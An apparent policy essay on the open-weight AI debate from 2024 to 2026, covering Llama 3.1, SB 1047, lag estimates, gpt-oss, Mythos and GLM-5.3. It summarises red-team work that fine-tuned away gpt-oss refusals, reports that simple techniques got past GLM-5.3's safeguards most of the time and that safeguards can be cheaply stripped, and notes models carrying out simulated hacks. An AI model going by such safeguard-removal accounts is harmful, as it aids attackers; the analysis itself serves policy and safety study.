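On 23 July 2024, a week before NTIA published its report, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. The 405-billion-parameter model rivalled the best closed models on many standard tests, though running it required a server with several data-centre processors. Meta also dropped its ban on using Llama's outputs to train other models.

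In an open letter that day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook closed rivals. He wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so publishing them cost it little. On safety, he thought the starting point should be whether a model enables harm beyond what a quick web search does. This is a marginal-risk argument, but the baseline could also be a closed model with working safeguards. He also argued that large institutions with more computing power could keep small attackers in check. That is less reassuring for cyberattacks, where a small attacker may need only one flaw.

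On the same day, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) reported that the old "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps were converging. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had brought experts together in Italy that April, and 18 people signed the resulting paper, including Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of GovAI's report, and two of Kapoor's co-authors. The signatories agreed that open models were a positive and lasting part of AI, and that there was no compelling evidence that any major company had published one it clearly shouldn't have. They also agreed that some future models would need "precautionary friction", such as staged release or structured access.

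This shows common ground, but not necessarily that anyone had changed their mind. Seger and her colleagues had already accepted existing open models in 2023. The signatories left 17 questions open and described the main dispute as where to draw the line in specific cases.

California's legislature tried to set a threshold in SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models that took more than $100 million and 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it too contained a version of the marginal-risk test. Llama 3.1 405B had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under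 the threshold, but its successors might have exceeded it.

The dispute over open weights was about who was responsible for altered copies. After amendments, the bill would not have required developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control, but it would still have required them to take reasonable care that versions other people had cheaply fine-tuned did not cause critical harm. Kapoor and colleagues had objected to duties of this kind, as had Stanford HAI. Supporters of the bill, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought the duties were modest given the possible harm. Meta, Google and OpenAI all opposed the bill, so the opposition was not simply a defence of open weights.

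Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing and, like NTIA, did not rule out regulation.

### How far behind are open models?

Commenters had given NTIA very different estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI, a medical AI company, estimated six months to a year. Meta thought no general estimate was possible. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag.

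In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a measurement of how far open models trail closed ones in one dangerous skill, cyber. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of experience. AISI then found the earlier closed model with the most similar results and compared release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched a closed model released five months before it.

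AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack by themselves. Attacking its simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treated this as weaker evidence because it had few such networks, and they lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

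AISI probably overestimated the lag slightly, because it did little to get the best performance out of the open models. The 2025 figures also came from internal tests, and the results covered only cyber skills. AISI did not claim that open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which also matched the model to Opus 4.6 on cyber skills, but to a closed model from December 2025 on overall ability. The choice of tests can greatly change the estimated gap. DeepSeek's V4 model was about two months behind on the results DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which were private.

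Later estimates vary in the same way. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open model only 93 days behind on general ability in December 2026.

These results are also relevant to the 2024 judgement that open models added little to the risk of cyberattacks. In a joint UK AISI / CAISI test in July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due for release within days, completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it. Closed models did better, but their developers can watch for misuse and ban users. The head start defenders get before open models catch up therefore matters more than it did when neither kind of model could do much.

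### What a delay buys

Withholding the weights of a model with a dangerous capability keeps that capability out of open circulation only until another developer publishes an equally capable open model. If the first developer also plans to publish after a delay, the delay ends with whichever release comes first. OpenAI took almost nine months to publish the full GPT-2 model, but the Brown students' copy appeared after about six, so the last part of the wait achieved very little.

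The value of a five-month lag depends on how quickly defenders can use it. If they need six months to fix the flaws that the model can find, immediate publication leaves them exposed for six months. A four-month lag reduces that to two months, and a seven-month lag lets them finish in time. The lag only helps if defenders can use the closed model in the meantime, so giving them access matters as much as denying attackers the weights. The benefit can recur if developers withhold each new model, because attackers who rely on open weights then stay several months behind.

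No single developer controls the lag between closed and open models. If one leading company publishes its best model, the lag disappears for everyone. It could also grow if open developers lose their funding. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, told NTIA that this funding could vanish "at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals".

Closed developers may also be helping their competitors catch up. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, of "distilling" Anthropic's technology, or training a model on another model's outputs. If he is right, the lag depends partly on how well closed developers can stop customers from copying their models through the API. Preventing such copying was one of the controls Shevlane proposed in 2022.

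## DeepSeek, Qwen and gpt-oss: 2025 and after

For most of 2024 the best open-weight models came from American companies, above all Meta, so an American decision to withhold weights could have kept many of the best models from the public. That began to change in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, which overtook the leading American open models in users' ratings. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's licence let anyone use, alter and sell R1, and train other models on its outputs.

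R1 raised what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, the likelihood that attackers would get a capability even if a developer withheld it. An attacker whom OpenAI had banned could now download a comparable model from a company outside the reach of American regulators. The strongest closed models stayed some months ahead, so withholding their weights still delayed attackers, but the length of the delay now depended largely on Chinese companies.

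### Qwen and the download figures

R1 got more attention, but far more people downloaded Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. Qwen comes in many sizes, some small enough to run on a laptop. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, mainly through Hugging Face, the site where most developers share them.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
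|---|---|---|
| Total downloads of Chinese models | 97 million (March 2025) | 1.15 billion (March 2026) |
| Total downloads of American models | 177 million (March 2025) | 723 million (March 2026) |
| Qwen's share of new adapted models | 1% (January 2024) | 69% (February 2026) |
| Llama's share of new adapted models | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) |
| Chinese share of open-model use on OpenRouter, a service that runs models for customers | 2.8% (late 2024) | 72.7% (January 2026) |

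Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because Hugging Face counts every request for a model file, including those from automated software tests, but a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people counts only once. The OpenRouter figures, which measure use, also shifted toward Chinese models. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, while dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models. Qwen's lead is therefore good evidence of what developers build on but weak evidence about dangerous capabilities.

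### Altman's remark and the AI Action Plan

Eleven days after R1 appeared, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would release model weights. Altman answered that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" (Willison, 2025). He added that some colleagues disagreed and that a new open-source strategy was not OpenAI's highest priority.

Altman also admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had commercial reasons to change course too, because business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and a fully closed approach was harder to justify as rivals caught up. Nothing in Altman's answer suggests that he had come to think open weights were safer.

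The US government's reasoning was shifting too. On the day DeepSeek published R1, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had led to NTIA's report. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for leading open models "founded on American values". Some of its reasons were familiar, such as freeing start-ups from dependence on a single closed supplier and letting organisations with sensitive data keep it in-house. It also gave the strategic reason that open models could become the standard in business and research worldwide, so it mattered whose models they were.

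The administration let developers decide whether to publish their weights. It planned to test frontier models for national security risks, but it did not adopt the kind of thresholds for open weights that NTIA had sketched. NTIA had mostly asked whether the danger justified restrictions, while the Action Plan focused more on what America would lose if everyone else built on Chinese models.

### gpt-oss

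On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) described two versions. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, and it can run on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. It came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models, on reasoning tests. The 21-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has.

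Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Unlike Meta's licence for Llama 2, it has no clause excluding very large companies.

OpenAI said it wanted gpt-oss to help smaller organisations and poorer countries that might lack the budget for closed models. Companies could also run the models on their own machines and keep their data there. OpenAI hoped safety researchers would study the models' written reasoning, which it had not trained to look acceptable because such training might teach a model to hide misbehaviour. It also wanted the world to build on capable open models made in the United States.

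The release was a limited change in OpenAI's policy. Goldman (2025) noted in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company was keeping its most valuable technology private. OpenAI recommended its API to customers who wanted built-in tools or models that handle images.

### Playing the attacker

OpenAI based its safety case on an experiment reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, in which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before its release. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refused dangerous requests, but those tests reveal little about how the model behaves once somebody has trained the refusals away. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could improve a finished model but not build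 one from scratch.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to almost zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared both versions with OpenAI's closed o3 model and three Chinese open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

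Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model reaches the "High" danger level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so o3 served as a reference point.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. In cybersecurity, it did worse than o3 on every test, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available but would not substantially advance them.

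If anything, the comparison with the Chinese models overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same malicious training. The comparison with the danger threshold is less certain. A determined attacker might collect better data or build better tools than they did. Most of the biology tests also used harmless questions as proxies for dangerous work, so a model's score on them does not show how far a novice using the model would get in a laboratory.

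OpenAI cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half, but the model still did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This result was discouraging for anyone hoping to make open models safe by removing dangerous knowledge.

OpenAI had handled the release of GPT-2 very differently. In 2019 it published that model in stages and looked for misuse between them, so it relied on what attackers did in public. In 2025 its own testers did what an attacker might do, and then it published both sizes of gpt-oss on the same day. This testing produced better evidence, while OpenAI could still decide against release, but it covered only the threats that the testers chose. The worst-case study did not examine spam, impersonation or fake news, OpenAI's main reasons for withholding GPT-2.

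### The ratchet

OpenAI defended releasing gpt-oss partly by arguing that comparable open models already existed. Every later developer can make the same argument and cite gpt-oss as an example. Suppose five companies in turn each publish a model that scores three points above the best open one on a test of dangerous biology. Each can truthfully say it added little, but together they have raised the score by fifteen points without anyone deciding that the total increase was acceptable.

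Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large step, and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI did so by checking gpt-oss against its High threshold. A fixed threshold stops this gradual increase for a company that respects it, but OpenAI set the threshold itself, and it doesn't bind anyone else. Wallace and colleagues also expected that, if progress continued, even small open models might eventually reach it.

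OpenAI was partly relying on a version of the argument that somebody else will publish anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe had refused to count. Unlike a ceiling that one company sets for itself, a shared ceiling would weaken that argument because it would also bind the company's rivals.

### Meta becomes more careful

Mark Zuckerberg became more cautious about open release less than a week before the gpt-oss release. In a public letter on "personal superintelligence" on 30 July 2025, he wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier he had argued that open models would be safer than the alternatives.

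Zuckerberg's two letters do not strictly contradict each other, because the reason for caution grows stronger as models become more capable. But Meta's market position had also changed. In 2024 it could present Llama as the model the world would build on, but by September 2025 Qwen had overtaken Llama in total downloads, according to Lambert and Brand. A company has less to gain from releasing weights once its model is no longer the standard, so it is hard to tell how much of Meta's new caution was about safety.

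### Restricted release returns

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. Anthropic's later account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), called it the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (working methods of breaking into software through a flaw) from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

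This was structured access much as Shevlane had described it, but Anthropic openly treated it as temporary protection. It expected other developers to reach the same capability and wanted to give defenders a head start. The number of flaws defenders found suggests that the head start was useful, although finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and users install the fix.

Customers also saw that year how abruptly access to a closed model can end. In June the US government limited two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights one day later. Customers who had built on Fable 5 had a new reason to want a model they could not lose access to.

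### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap and very capable open model that alarmed American companies and officials. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, possibly by imposing sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American ones. The technology industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories included Nvidia, Meta and Amazon. Google and OpenAI joined late, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 signatories by early August.

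The signatories' best argument was about concentrated power. If a handful of companies hold all the advanced models, everyone else depends on their prices, judgement and security. A break-in or a hidden fault at one of them can affect a large part of the economy, and outsiders may not be able to detect it. With open weights, a hospital or a small manufacturer can keep its data in-house, adapt a model to its own work and continue using it if a supplier changes its terms. Defenders can also use models as capable as the attackers' to study attacks.

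The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they opposed a ban and wanted protections aimed at demonstrated harms. Many of them had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them. Those interests do not make the argument about dependence wrong, and the suspension of Fable 5 a few weeks earlier was a concrete example of such dependence.

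Anthropic did not sign. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its closed-model business. Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals from using them.

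Amodei proposed tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He rejected the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he argued that a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

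Both sides opposed a ban and admitted that open weights can be dangerous. But the signatories wanted to act on harm that had been demonstrated, whereas Amodei wanted developers to test for it before release. The signatories' approach is reasonable and less burdensome where the damage would be limited and repairable. It is a poor fit for pandemics, because the first demonstrated harm could be enormous.

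Testing every model under the same rule would still affect open developers more. If a closed model fails, its developer can still sell it with filters and monitoring, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filters, so testers have to assume they are gone. This unequal effect reflects a real difference in risk, but it also means that the choice of threshold could decide whether open models near the frontier remain legal. Amodei conceded that effective testing would have to be global and include China.

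### GLM-5.3

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

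Seven years after GPT-2, staged release had thus reached China, though with a delay of only two weeks. That is long enough for a few partners to run tests but far too short to repair the world's software. Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those systems and fine-tune it to stop refusing.

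In September Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in the result, but the US government's CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

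GLM-5.3's weights came out roughly five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a real but short advantage, close to the lag AISI had measured in July.

### Congress and Chinese models

American politicians worried about the number of Chinese models in American products. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) on companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool. The chairmen found that companies choose these models because they are cheap,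 adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones.

The chairmen compared this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They feared that Chinese models might behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that American companies would come to depend on them. They also noted that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, although it might lose access to later versions. Hidden behaviour is a better reason for concern, because having the weights does not yet let anyone establish everything a model will do. If Beijing did stop its companies from publishing their best weights, American decisions to withhold weights would matter more again, because there would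 be fewer substitutes.

They also cited a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. NTIA had no such reports when it looked for evidence in 2024. A single case cannot show how large the marginal risk is, but it is harder to dismiss than a laboratory test.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations, as summarised in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), included a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an initiative to build American open-weight alternatives. Amodei's objection to bans is weaker against this one, which is meant to protect the government's own systems, not to stop criminals. The initiative is in tension with the chairmen's warning that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few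 thousand dollars. An American open model good enough to replace GLM-5.3 would probably have many of the same hacking abilities, and attackers could strip its safeguards too.
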